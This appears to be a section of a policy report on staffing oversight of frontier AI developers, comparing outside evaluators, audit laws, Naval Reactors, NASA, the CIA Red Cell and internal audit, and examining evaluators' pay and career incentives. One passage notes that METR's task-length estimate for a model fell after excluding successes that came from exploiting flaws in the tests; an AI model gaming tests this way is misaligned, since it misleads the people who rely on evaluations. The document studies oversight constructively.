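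Outside inspectors can have close ties to AI companies, as METR's disclosures show. METR takes no payment from these companies, apart from free use of their products for its research, but it shares a building with some of their staff. Some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs such ties against the skills it needs. A complete ban on them might leave it without enough people to do the work.

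### What the new laws require

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes three American state laws that will affect who can do this work, along with several proposals.

| Law | What it requires | From |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | An organisation that wants the state's designation as an independent verifier must show expertise, independence and documented methods | 2028 |
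| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state | 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have a yearly audit of catastrophic risk by an independent third party | 2028 |

SB 813 has the most direct test of independence, but it does not require any developer to hire a verifier. Illinois requires large developers to have an audit, so its definition of "independent" may matter more in practice. According to Kalkar and colleagues, none of the three laws limits how many years an assessor can spend with one developer. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

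Yearly audits will create long relationships even if each visit is short. An Illinois auditor who keeps the same client could be on her fifth audit by 2032, and the state would then face a question about rotation that accounting regulators have argued over for decades. The earlier audit research suggests changing the lead auditor but keeping the organisation, at least until the field is large enough for developers to have a real choice of auditing organisations.

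*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter protections. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships with developers, standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between industry and audit jobs, in either direction, would have to wait before starting. The paper also calls for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that embedded evaluation centres on what developers need. They want independent assessors to examine AI products where people use them, for example in hiring, as well as inside the companies that train the models.

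### Four months or ten years

The differences in length are very large, even allowing for how differently these people work.

| Assessor | Time with one company |
|---|---|
| SecureBio, testing GPT-6 Astra | 4 working days |
| METR and Redwood Research, investigating the Hugging Face attack | 6 days over three visits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks, with about 8 more planned |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months |
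| ECB supervisory coordinator | 3 to 5 years |
| Lead examiner at a large US bank | About 5 years |
| NRC resident inspector | Up to 10 years |

Team size makes up some of the difference. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will put in two person-years, as much as two resident inspectors put in at a plant in a year. They can also read far more at once than one person could. But they will all see the same four months, while a resident inspector sees the plant before, during and after its problems.

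An evaluator who has only a few days may do little more than work out how to run the test properly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of what can go wrong. Scores depend heavily on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work, and on how much computing the model can use. In one set of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, allowing ten times as much text processing improved performance by up to 59%, and the results were still rising at the limit. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, and a hurried evaluator could easily have published that figure. The estimate dropped to about 6 hours after people read the transcripts and excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

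METR and Redwood, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, they stayed for six and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, their report would have relied on incomplete evidence.

Over several months, an evaluator has time to notice such gaps, ask for more data and repeat a test. Apollo should also be able to follow at least part of a model's development, whereas a tester who arrives just before launch sees only the result. Four months is much better than four days, and may be enough for a narrow technical question.

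A long stay mainly helps an inspector learn about the company. A resident inspector can see whether a repair promised in one year still works three years later, and whether managers cut corners when a restart is running late. An AI developer's habits probably last longer than any of its models. An inspector who stayed at OpenAI for two years could check whether staff still read the alerts from a monitor they had installed after an incident, or whether a rule about internal testing still applied after two reorganisations.

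Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors periodically examine slow-moving things such as governance and safety culture in depth, use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, and carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. OpenAI's first agreements are for short stays, which suit the technical subjects they cover. Checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments would take longer, and none of the four evaluators has that job.

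Short stays give evaluators less time to make friends at a company, but whether that makes them more independent depends on who decides if they come back. The NRC recovers as much of its budget as it can through fees from the companies it regulates, so nuclear plants also pay for their own inspection. But they can't choose their inspectors or decline to renew one who has been difficult. Apollo, METR and Transluce need OpenAI's agreement for every new stay, and a six-week assessment comes up for renewal much sooner than a seven-year posting.

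METR and Redwood have been unusually frank about this pressure. They stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that worries about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls when they wrote, edited and redacted the report. Six days was hardly long enough to develop the loyalty that rotation is supposed to prevent, and a shorter visit would not have removed their concern about future access.

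A developer could reduce that pressure by agreeing at the start to a longer period, perhaps two years, and to end it early only for a stated reason such as a security breach. The evaluator could then replace its people a few at a time, with an overlap like the NRC's, so that nobody stayed too long. If the developer also let a regulator or an independent fund choose the next evaluator, the current one would have less to gain from softening its final report.

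## How do high-stakes organisations staff internal oversight?

Unlike outside inspectors, internal overseers work for the organisation they are judging, and may later report to someone whose project they delayed. The US Navy, NASA, the CIA and most large companies have all had to fill such jobs, and they differ most in how long they keep people in them and where those people go next.

| Arrangement | Recruits | Length of stay | Reports to | Usual next job |
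|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Young engineers and nuclear-trained naval officers | Often decades; eight years for the director | A director who answers to the Navy and the Department of Energy | A more senior post in the same programme |
| NASA Engineering and Safety Center | Experienced engineers, mostly from NASA | Long for the core staff; one assessment for the rest | NASA's chief engineer | Their usual engineering job |
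| CIA Red Cell | Analysts from other parts of the agency | A few months to about two years | Senior CIA officials | Ordinary analysis |
| Rotational internal audit | Graduates, or employees from other departments | Usually a few years | A head of audit who answers to the board | Management |

### Long careers at Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than thirty years. When he left in 1982, President Reagan's Executive Order 12344 set an eight-year term for his successors, which is very long for a senior military post. The director answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and so has a superior outside the Navy if an admiral wants a ship back at sea early.

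Rickover interviewed would-be nuclear officers himself, and later directors have done the same. Engineers at Naval Reactors headquarters often join near the start of their careers and stay for decades. After the loss of a space shuttle in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied Naval Reactors as a possible model for NASA. According to the board's report, Naval Reactors records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to relax one can find out why it exists. Key headquarters staff also take turns in field posts, where they continue to work on naval reactors and see how crews operate and maintain the equipment.

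A director who stays eight years will probably still be in office when some of the faults in his early decisions are discovered. None of the three heads of Preparedness at OpenAI stayed a year. Directors can still leave before their term ends, as John Richardson did in 2015, when he became the Navy's most senior officer after less than three years in the post. His successor, James Caldwell, stayed for more than eight. Most directors have retired when they left the post, which gives them little reason to please a future boss. That protection could weaken if later directors started hoping for a promotion like Richardson's.

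The Navy counts more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. It is hard to say how much long careers contributed, because Naval Reactors also controls the design, training and operating rules. The same people direct and approve the design work, so the office is not independent in the way an auditor is. An AI developer that copied only the long careers would get very experienced evaluators who could still be overruled on every launch date.

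### Technical authority at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry in February 2003, killing its seven crew. Insulating foam had hit the wing during launch, and engineers had asked without success for images that might have shown the damage. The investigation board found that NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the programmes they had to challenge. It recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

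NASA first gave authority over technical requirements to individual experts, whom it called warrant holders, and about a year later moved it to the engineering departments of its centres. A project's chief engineer can now refuse to waive a technical requirement even if the project manager wants it waived. If the two can't agree, each can take the dispute up a separate chain of command, ultimately to NASA's administrator. Most of these chief engineers have made their careers at NASA, and they usually go on to other senior engineering jobs there.

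In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, but this doesn't show that Griffin was right, because risky launches usually succeed. The two men could not veto the launch, but the people deciding on it knew that they opposed it and why, whereas the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing had struggled to get a hearing.

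NASA set up the Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to give second opinions. A small permanent staff draws on specialists from NASA's centres, companies and universities, who join a team for one assessment and then return to their usual work. Senior experts called Technical Fellows lead a standing network for each discipline, such as structures or software. Headquarters funds the Center, so a programme manager can't cut its budget after an unfavourable report. The Center's first director, Ralph Roe, had managed vehicle engineering for the shuttle during Columbia's last flight, so NASA evidently valued knowledge of the programme more than independence from it.

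Borrowing specialists like this would let an AI developer get a second opinion without moving anyone permanently, but the developer may have too few specialists to do it. NASA has ten centres, so it can usually find a structures engineer who has never worked on the vehicle under review. A developer with four virologists will struggle to find one who had no part in the evaluation under review, and may have to look outside the company.

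### Short tours as a critic

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, set up the Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to produce ideas that the agency's regular analysts were missing. Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) describes it as a small group of analysts who write short, speculative papers for senior officials. The CIA picked many of the early members more for their imagination and clear writing than for knowledge of terrorism.

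Short tours suit red-team work because colleagues learn to ignore someone who has disagreed with them for ten years, and a professional critic may lose touch with how ordinary analysts work. An analyst on loan from another desk has some of the distance that Zenko argues a red team needs to be objective, and some of the familiarity it needs to know how the organisation really works.

A Red Cell paper can be useful even if it is wrong, because its purpose is to make officials reconsider what they believe. A biology evaluator who reports that a model could help someone grow a pathogen has to be right much more often. The Red Cell is therefore a poor guide to staffing the tests themselves, but a better one to staffing a challenge to the argument in a Risk Report. An interpretability researcher and a product engineer could spend a few weeks looking for ways the conclusion could be false even if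 all the evidence were true. They would need to follow the reasoning, but would not have to run a virology test.

Military red teams mostly criticise plans. The US Army began training officers for this at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004. Graduates worked on commanders' staffs and then returned to ordinary military careers. The British Ministry of Defence's guide to red teaming advises commanders to assemble a team that suits the problem and to deal directly with its leader. In both countries, officers may have to criticise the plans of people who will soon write their performance reports.

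Organisations can reduce the career risk of objecting by recruiting people at the end of their careers. For Millennium Challenge, a huge American war game in 2002, the organisers asked Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general with no promotion to lose, to command the enemy side. He sank much of the simulated American fleet early in the game. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and he gave up the role in protest. A virologist who has just retired from a government laboratory might be similarly candid at an AI developer, although she would need help with the software.

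### Internal audit as a training ground

Internal auditors check whether their company's controls work, such as the rule that nobody should both approve an invoice and pay it. Some do this for their whole careers, but many companies also use the internal audit department to train managers. These companies either hire graduates they plan to move into management or bring in employees from other departments for a few years. A 2009 report by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main association, found that most Fortune 500 companies systematically moved internal auditors into operational management, according to *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015).

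Companies have good reasons to staff internal audit by functional rotation, in which employees work as auditors temporarily before moving to other jobs in the company. Ambitious people who would never accept a permanent audit job will do one for two years if it helps their careers. Someone from purchasing knows how purchasing staff get around the rules. The company also gains managers who understand why the controls exist. But an auditor who hopes to join a division next year has a reason to go easy on the person who runs it.

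External auditors, who certify a company's accounts, can save time by relying on work that internal auditors have done, provided they trust it. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground on the External Auditor's Reliance Decision* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) found that companies that used internal audit as a training ground for managers paid higher audit fees. In an experiment in the same paper, external auditors considered the internal auditors at such companies less objective but no less competent.

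The higher fees may reflect extra checking, or these companies may be harder to audit for some other reason. The experiment avoids this ambiguity because the researchers chose what each participant read about the company. However, it measured what external auditors believed about internal auditors, who may in fact have been fair.

Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairs of audit committees (the board members who oversee a company's accounts and its auditors) to work out how rotation might affect financial reporting. They then compared companies with and without rotational programmes, and found lower-quality reporting at those with the programmes.

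Christ and colleagues found that three safeguards reduced the harm: keeping the same people leading or supervising internal audit, having an audit committee oversee the department, and having management oversee and direct it. Management oversight may help because inexperienced staff benefit from clear direction, even when it comes from the managers they are supposed to check. Still, a company would be unwise to rely on management oversight if it suspected that its managers were the problem.

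It is hard to tell whether the rotating auditors did worse because they were thinking of their next boss or because they left just as they became good at the job. The objectivity ratings in Messier's experiment point to the first explanation, and the value of stable leadership is consistent with both. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) found that internal auditors monitored financial reporting effectively only if they were both competent and independent. By that standard, an AI developer gains little from a skilled engineer who evaluates her old team while hoping to rejoin it, or from an independent newcomer who doesn't know the subject.

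*Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting* describes another experiment, in which participants judged managers less likely to manipulate a company's earnings when internal audit was not a training ground, although the effect depended on how often the auditors ran their checks. This is again evidence about perceptions, but it suggests that a developer with a rotating safety team might have more trouble persuading outsiders to believe its reports, even if they were honest.

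The risk to independence is greater when the head of internal audit is also on a temporary rotation. Someone from the finance department may have worked for the chief financial officer and may do so again. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* set out safeguards that the Institute of Internal Auditors recommended for this case. The audit committee should help choose and assess the head of audit, and should scrutinise especially closely how thoroughly the auditors cover the department that person came from and expects to return to. If possible, the head of audit should also report to someone outside that department.

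An AI developer that recruited its head of evaluation from model training could adopt the same rules. A board committee might ask whether the training team's safeguards had been tested less since she arrived. The institute's professional standards also presume that auditors aren't objective about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. That rule doesn't cover the job an auditor might want next, which is often a greater temptation to be lenient.

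The accounting evidence is the most direct test of functional rotation available, but an organisation probably loses less when an auditor leaves than when an evaluator does. Financial controls change slowly and are fairly similar across divisions, so a capable newcomer can learn them in months, while the virology an evaluator may need takes far longer to learn.

### Auditing the evaluators

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) that AI developers should have internal audit departments. None seemed to have one, based on the public information he reviewed. He starts from a division of work common in banks and other large companies. Research and product teams manage the risks of what they build, risk and compliance staff help and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole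 arrangement works. The auditors report to the board, which would otherwise have to rely on what executives choose to tell it.

Most evaluators and oversight staff would fall into the first two groups, so internal auditors would examine their work rather than replace them. A chief risk officer might tell the board that the risk from a model is low, and the head of internal audit would then say how far to trust the method behind that conclusion.

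Schuett suggests, for example, that the auditors could ask how the company chose which dangerous abilities to test for, and find out what other developers test. They could try to predict later test results from earlier ones, to help the company see how well its tests generalise. They could sit in on discussions of alarming results, because the people who build a model have reasons to play such results down. Staff could also take complaints to the auditors, an option Bobby Boutris lacked at the FAA.

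Staffing an internal audit department at an AI developer would be difficult because few people know both AI and internal audit. Schuett suggests hiring some professional auditors and training them in AI, and training some AI governance experts in audit. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. If so, auditors who report to the board would be less independent than the organisation chart suggests, and the developer would still need oversight from outsiders.

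*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses practical questions that Schuett left open. It distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Checking whether a dangerous-capability test reflects what a model can do requires AI specialists, who are scarce, and the results go out of date quickly. Checking access controls, monitoring or incident response requires skills that ordinary IT and security auditors have. Checking who may approve a release, and whether they followed the rules, mostly involves interviewing people and reviewing documents.

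Career generalists could therefore do much of this work, but not all of it. When attackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017 through a known flaw it had failed to patch, the company had risk registers and incident policies on paper. Auditors who had read only those documents might have been satisfied. At an AI developer, someone has to be able to open the monitoring system and check whether the alerts are real.

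Gomez and colleagues see most promise in a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. Permanent staff remember which faults the company promised to fix, and they can keep the most sensitive material inside the company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, for example, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the most sensitive evidence. A developer could also start with outsiders and hire its own auditors later, as Monzo, a British online bank, did when it moved from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 to a largely in-house department by 2024.

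Auditors could come from the developer's own safety teams, which have much of the expertise. Gomez and colleagues warn that these auditors may be less independent when auditing controls they recently helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. At a small developer, a cooling-off period could keep the best-qualified auditor off the most important audit of the year. Borrowing an outside auditor for that audit would cost less than one might expect.

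### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, argued in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that AI developers lacked people from older safety professions. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", keeping nuclear reactors from melting down, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces these remarks from TechCrunch's report on the essay.

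He was well placed to notice. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had also helped to draft the Preparedness Framework, so he must have dealt with many of the people working on catastrophic risk. But he was describing the people he had met, and a company of OpenAI's size could employ a former reactor engineer in security or its data centres without his knowing. His claim is good evidence that such people were not prominent in the safety work he saw.

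OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and he mentioned stronger security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. In the statement Bot Mutiny carried, he did not dispute the claim about colleagues' backgrounds or promise to hire differently. More work with outside evaluators partly addresses the wider complaint, but most of those evaluators are AI specialists too.

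Robinson mainly proposed that AI companies rely more on safety expertise from other fields, Mint reported. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). He gave NPR the example of an aircraft mechanic who may be tired and tick the wrong box, but whose mistake doesn't cause a crash because airports have enough backup (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

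For an evaluation team, backup of this kind means having a second person who is able to catch the first one's mistakes and has time to look for them. One overworked virologist is not enough, however good she is. Between launches, the second virologist may seem unnecessary, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to give her other work. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance even to consider big changes.

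A former airline safety manager would know how to investigate a near miss, get staff to report their own mistakes and check that a repair had fixed the fault. Those skills suit internal audit and incident work much better than domain evaluation, where she could not replace a virologist. OpenAI could hire several people like her without moving any of its current evaluators.

### Where the comparison fails

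Most of these organisations oversee technology that changes slowly. The Navy has used broadly the same type of reactor since the 1950s, so an engineer's experience from twenty years ago is still useful. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would fall between annual audits. Schuett expects audit methods for AI to become outdated quickly as well. An AI developer that kept its evaluators for decades would have to retrain them repeatedly in testing methods.

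People in older industries also know much more about how things go wrong. After the Columbia shuttle disaster, investigators settled an argument about whether foam could badly damage a wing by firing a block of it at a wing panel, which punched a hole in the panel. AI developers are trying to prevent some catastrophes that have never happened. Schuett points out that they have little historical data and often have to rely on forecasts. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model could help someone start an epidemic, nobody can safely test who is right. It is therefore harder to tell whether ten years' experience has improved an overseer's judgement or only made them more confident.

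Developers can learn from other organisations' disasters as well as their own. Naval Reactors taught the lessons of NASA's Challenger accident to more than 5,000 of its people. A rocket booster has little in common with a submarine reactor, but they studied how managers had talked themselves into launching. Every AI developer could study the Hugging Face attack in the same way, including those whose models were not involved.

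The largest difference may be that staff at AI developers have worked there for less time. After three and a half years, Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so nobody there could yet have completed an eight-year term. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic doubled its staff to 1,300 by 2025, so about half the people an auditor interviewed that year could have been new.

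An AI developer needs to write down its reasons even more than Naval Reactors does, because the evaluator who set a threshold may have left before anyone asks why.

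## Do pay and promotion reward finding problems?

Everyone at an AI developer can see whether a model was released on time, but not whether an evaluator's warning prevented an accident. Suppose an evaluator holds a model back for two weeks while engineers strengthen a safeguard, and the model then causes no trouble. Her manager can see the two-week delay but can't tell whether it prevented a disaster or was unnecessary.

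Government agencies have the same difficulty. Tirole (1993) pointed out in *The Internal Organization of Government* that nobody can reliably measure how well the US State Department promotes the country's long-term security. A tax office can count the money its collectors bring in, but collectors who concentrate on the total may annoy taxpayers. He argued that officials' pay should therefore depend only weakly on measured results. He also noted that many agencies have no rival to compare them with. An AI developer's biology evaluators are in a similar position unless an outside team tests the same model. If one does, their manager can at least ask why one team found something that the other missed.

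### Counted and uncounted work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do when it can measure only part of a job. In one of their examples, exams measure a teacher's success in teaching basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for exam results may lead the teacher to neglect the rest. The cyber red-teaming post at OpenAI also combines work that is easy to measure with work that is not. The red-teamer runs tests at scale, which are easy to count, but also has to distinguish a mere benchmark failure from behaviour that would help a real attacker. A week spent making that distinction may produce only a paragraph in a report.

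In simplified notation, the best bonus for each extra unit of counted work is:

b = (V − kU) / (1 + R)

V is the value to the employer of one more unit of counted work, and U is the value of one more unit of uncounted work. The employee gives up k units of uncounted work for each extra unit of counted work. R is the cost of risk, which grows if the measure is unreliable or the employee dislikes an uncertain income. An unreliable measure makes the best bonus smaller. But if kU, the value of the uncounted work given up, is larger than V, the employer shouldn't pay a bonus, even if it can measure the counted work perfectly.

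Suppose an evaluator works 40 hours a week (the numbers here are invented). On a flat salary, she spends 20 hours on standard tests, which take two hours each, and 20 on investigation, such as reading odd transcripts or checking whether an answer key is wrong. Her manager then offers her $50 for each completed test, which works out to $25 per hour of testing. She thinks the even split was right, so she dislikes moving away from it. Moving one hour from investigation to testing bothers her as much as losing $2.50, the second hour as much as losing $5, and each further hour $2.50 more than the one before. She stops after ten hours, because an eleventh would bother her more than losing $25. She now completes 15 tests a week instead of 10, and investigates for 10 hours instead of 20.

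Her manager sees a 50% improvement. But if an hour of testing is worth $100 to the company and an hour of investigation is worth $150, the company has gained $1,000 of testing and lost $1,500 of investigation. It also owes her $750 in bonuses. In the formula, k is 1, so V − kU is −$50 and the company would have done better to pay no bonus. If an hour of investigation were worth $60, the best bonus would be $40 an hour with R at 0, or $20 with R at 1.

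Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a flat wage can be best even for an employee who doesn't mind risk, if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work and the employee finds an hour of measured work as tiring as an hour of unmeasured work. They assumed that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for evaluators who took the job because they worry about dangerous models.

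In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who can separate tasks does better to give the easily measured ones to one employee, with strong incentives, and the rest to a colleague, with weak incentives. A bug bounty programme divides the work in roughly this way, with outsiders earning a reward for reporting flaws while a salaried red-teamer can spend a day on a suspicion that leads nowhere. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that some tasks can't be separated. This is often true in evaluation, because the person who runs a test is usually the first to see that a score looks wrong.

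OpenAI has also advertised for a researcher to work on both safety training and evaluations for AI agents. Someone who trains a safeguard will know where it is likely to be weak, which helps in testing it. But if her manager judges her by the model's safety scores, she has more reason to improve the scores than to look for failures they don't reflect.

An employer can also protect unmeasured work by limiting what else a person does. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rules against outside activities are most useful when an employer can't measure the main job well enough to reward it. By the same logic, an AI developer should be wary of asking evaluators to help with product launches in their spare hours, because they will get visible praise for the launch but not for the investigation they put off.

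### Who will judge the evaluator next?

An evaluator who gets no bonus may still want to impress whoever might hire or promote them later, an incentive economists call "career concerns". Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, found that better information about employees can either strengthen or weaken this incentive. A fuller record makes good work easier to notice, but once everyone knows how good someone is, another year of effort will do little to change their opinion.

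Holmström (1999) argues in *Managerial Incentive Problems* that career concerns can help or harm an employer, depending on how far what improves a person's prospects also improves the firm's results. For an evaluator, this depends heavily on who will judge her next.

Suppose a biology evaluator hopes to move to model training next year. The head of training will remember whether she worked quickly, understood his deadlines and raised any false alarms. She has strong reason to find a bug that spoils his results, because he would want to know about it, but less reason to pursue a vague suspicion that could delay him by a month. A possible move doesn't always make an evaluator lenient, though, because some heads of training would be eager to hire the person who caught a serious problem.

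If she can instead win promotion only within oversight, the head of evaluation will judge her. He can tell a careful investigation from a lazy one and has no launch to protect. But she may be tempted to make her findings sound alarming, or to avoid criticising a test that he designed. She also has fewer posts to aim for and may get tired of waiting. The research on internal audit linked temporary postings to lower-quality financial reporting, which is some reason to prefer this path despite its drawbacks.

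A large company can't completely separate careers in oversight from careers in research. At OpenAI, one vice-president is responsible for both research and safety, so an evaluator could spend her whole career in oversight and still need the approval of someone who wants research to move quickly.

The same theory also favours specialists. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1998), by the same three economists, found that officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, especially if outsiders are unsure what those missions are. Specialisation strengthens them. If a virologist designs a good biology test, her colleagues know whom to credit. A generalist who notices that the biology and cyber reports contradict each other may get less credit, because each report has someone else's name on it. This is another reason to make reading the reports together somebody's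 main job.

Strong career concerns can still push people towards the wrong goal. Tirole argued that officials' ambitions form around a mission, that this mission need not be the one society would choose, and that more than one mission can sustain itself. For example, if an evaluation team is known for speed, outsiders will judge its members on speed, so each has a reason to work fast even if they would all prefer to be thorough. Another team with the same pay could become known for thoroughness, and its members would have as much reason to keep that reputation.

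Complaints can also distort career incentives. Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes a model by Leaver in which regulators tend to be too generous to the firms they regulate, and more so as their career concerns grow. Something similar could happen inside an AI developer. A product team will complain about a false alarm the same day, but nobody complains about a missed problem until something goes wrong. An evaluator who wants a reputation for good judgement may therefore focus on avoiding false alarms.

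### Rising targets and trial postings

Some economists have argued that moving people between jobs improves their incentives. Suppose an evaluator writes a script that lets her review 60 transcripts a day instead of 40. If her manager makes 60 the new target, she would have been better off keeping the script to herself and finishing early. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Ickes and Samuelson's *Job transfers and incentives in complex organizations* (1987) uses the ratchet effect to explain why Soviet enterprises and the US military routinely transferred people, even though each transfer wasted skills that were useful only in the old job. Someone who will soon leave a job has no reason to hide how much it can produce, because their successor will face the higher target.

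Transferring evaluators works only if the target stays with the job. If the evaluator takes her script to the next team, her new manager may raise the target there too. The evidence for the ratchet effect is also weaker than it once seemed. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) showed that the tests in earlier research could detect an effect where none existed. An AI developer could avoid the problem by not setting targets for transcripts, which would also keep the skills that a transfer wastes.

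The other argument for moving people between jobs is that it helps an employer learn who suits which job. *Job Rotation as a Learning Mechanism* (Ortega, 2001) compares rotation with keeping each employee in one job. If an employee stays in one job, her manager learns more about the same abilities, while a move reveals others. Ortega found that the gain from rotation is larger when the employer initially knows less about its employees and about which activities are worthwhile.

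In *The Adoption of Job Rotation*, Eriksson and Ortega (2003) used a survey of 1,605 Danish companies to test explanations for why employers rotate staff between jobs. About 20% of the companies rotated hourly paid workers, and about 6% rotated salaried staff. In the published version, Eriksson and Ortega (2006) found most support for the idea that employers rotate people to learn about them, and some for the idea that employees learn more by moving. They rejected the theory that rotation is meant to keep bored employees motivated. Rotation was more common in companies that were growing quickly or whose employees had not been there long.

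AI developers fit that description well. But the Danish study shows which companies chose rotation, not whether rotation improved their work, and its data didn't identify who moved or how often.

Ortega's argument is strongest for new evaluation engineers whose strengths nobody knows yet. A developer could give one of them two months each in biology, cybersecurity and monitoring, then let her settle where she does best. It would learn much less by moving a virologist with 15 years' experience, whose strengths are obvious from her CV.

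Regular moves may also become a route to promotion. Eriksson and Ortega described earlier studies of the finance department at an American drug company and of engineers at a large Japanese company. Both studies found that people who moved more often tended to rise faster. At the drug company, better performers also moved more often, so the moves may not have caused the promotions. But an ambitious evaluator who noticed such a pattern would probably still ask for a transfer.

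### Hiring people who already care

If a developer can't measure how vigilant its evaluators are, it could try to hire people who would be vigilant anyway. Canice Prendergast's *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004) examines this approach for officials such as police officers, social workers and tax inspectors, whose pay barely depends on what they do. He concludes that employers should often hire officials who are biased for or against the people they deal with.

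He argues that the right choice of official depends on whether the people being investigated want the truth found. A patient who may need heart surgery wants an accurate diagnosis, so a doctor who cares about him will investigate carefully. A tax cheat would prefer a careless inspector, so an inspector who sympathises with him has less reason to look hard. He concludes that the tax office should hire people who are somewhat hostile to those they investigate. Complaints can strengthen this case because people have little reason to report mistakes that benefit them. A customer who gets too little change will object, but one who gets too much can stay quiet, so the shop is less likely to learn of mistakes in the customer's favour.

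An evaluator's position is closer to the tax inspector's. The team whose model she tests will challenge a false alarm and has the data to do it, but it has little reason to challenge a false all-clear. Prendergast's reasoning suggests that a developer should hire evaluators who are more suspicious of its models than its executives are. But the theory is about public officials, and one of its assumptions fits evaluators badly. Prendergast assumes that the employer can see whatever the official finds, so a biased official may work harder but can't distort the findings. An evaluator can distort them through her choice of which transcripts to quote and how worried to sound. A colleague who reads a random sample of the transcripts could limit this problem.

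Prendergast found that if applicants disagree strongly enough about what a job should achieve, the job can attract both the people an employer most wants and the people it least wants, while those in between stay away. An AI developer might get applicants who fear the technology and others who mainly want to help launch it, but few who just want an accurate answer. Higher pay doesn't necessarily help, because it makes any given employee work harder to keep the job but also attracts people who care little about the work.

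A suspicious evaluator does less harm if someone else argues the other side. Tirole suggested that advocates for particular causes can produce valuable information about the case for and against a policy. A release committee might learn more from a worried evaluator and an optimistic product manager than from two people who both tried to be neutral, provided it could check the evidence behind each case.

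### What OpenAI pays

Job advertisements give some idea of what these staff earn. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of Preparedness would receive $555,000 a year plus equity, while SiliconANGLE gave the salary as $550,000. OpenAI's advertisements for other safety posts also offer equity. *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) and *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026) also mention performance-related bonuses for eligible employees.

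| Post at OpenAI | Advertised salary, before equity |
|---|---|
| Cyber red-team specialist | $198,000–320,000 |
| Alignment oversight researcher | $250,000–445,000 |
| Security preparedness lead, coding agents | $293,000–405,000 |
| Pretraining safety researcher | $295,000–445,000 |
| Frontier risk mitigations researcher | $295,000–445,000 |
| Preparedness researcher | $310,000–460,000 |
| Frontier cybersecurity risks researcher | $380,000–500,000 |
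| Agent safety training and evaluations researcher | $380,000–500,000 |
| Recursive self-improvement safety researcher | $380,000–500,000 |

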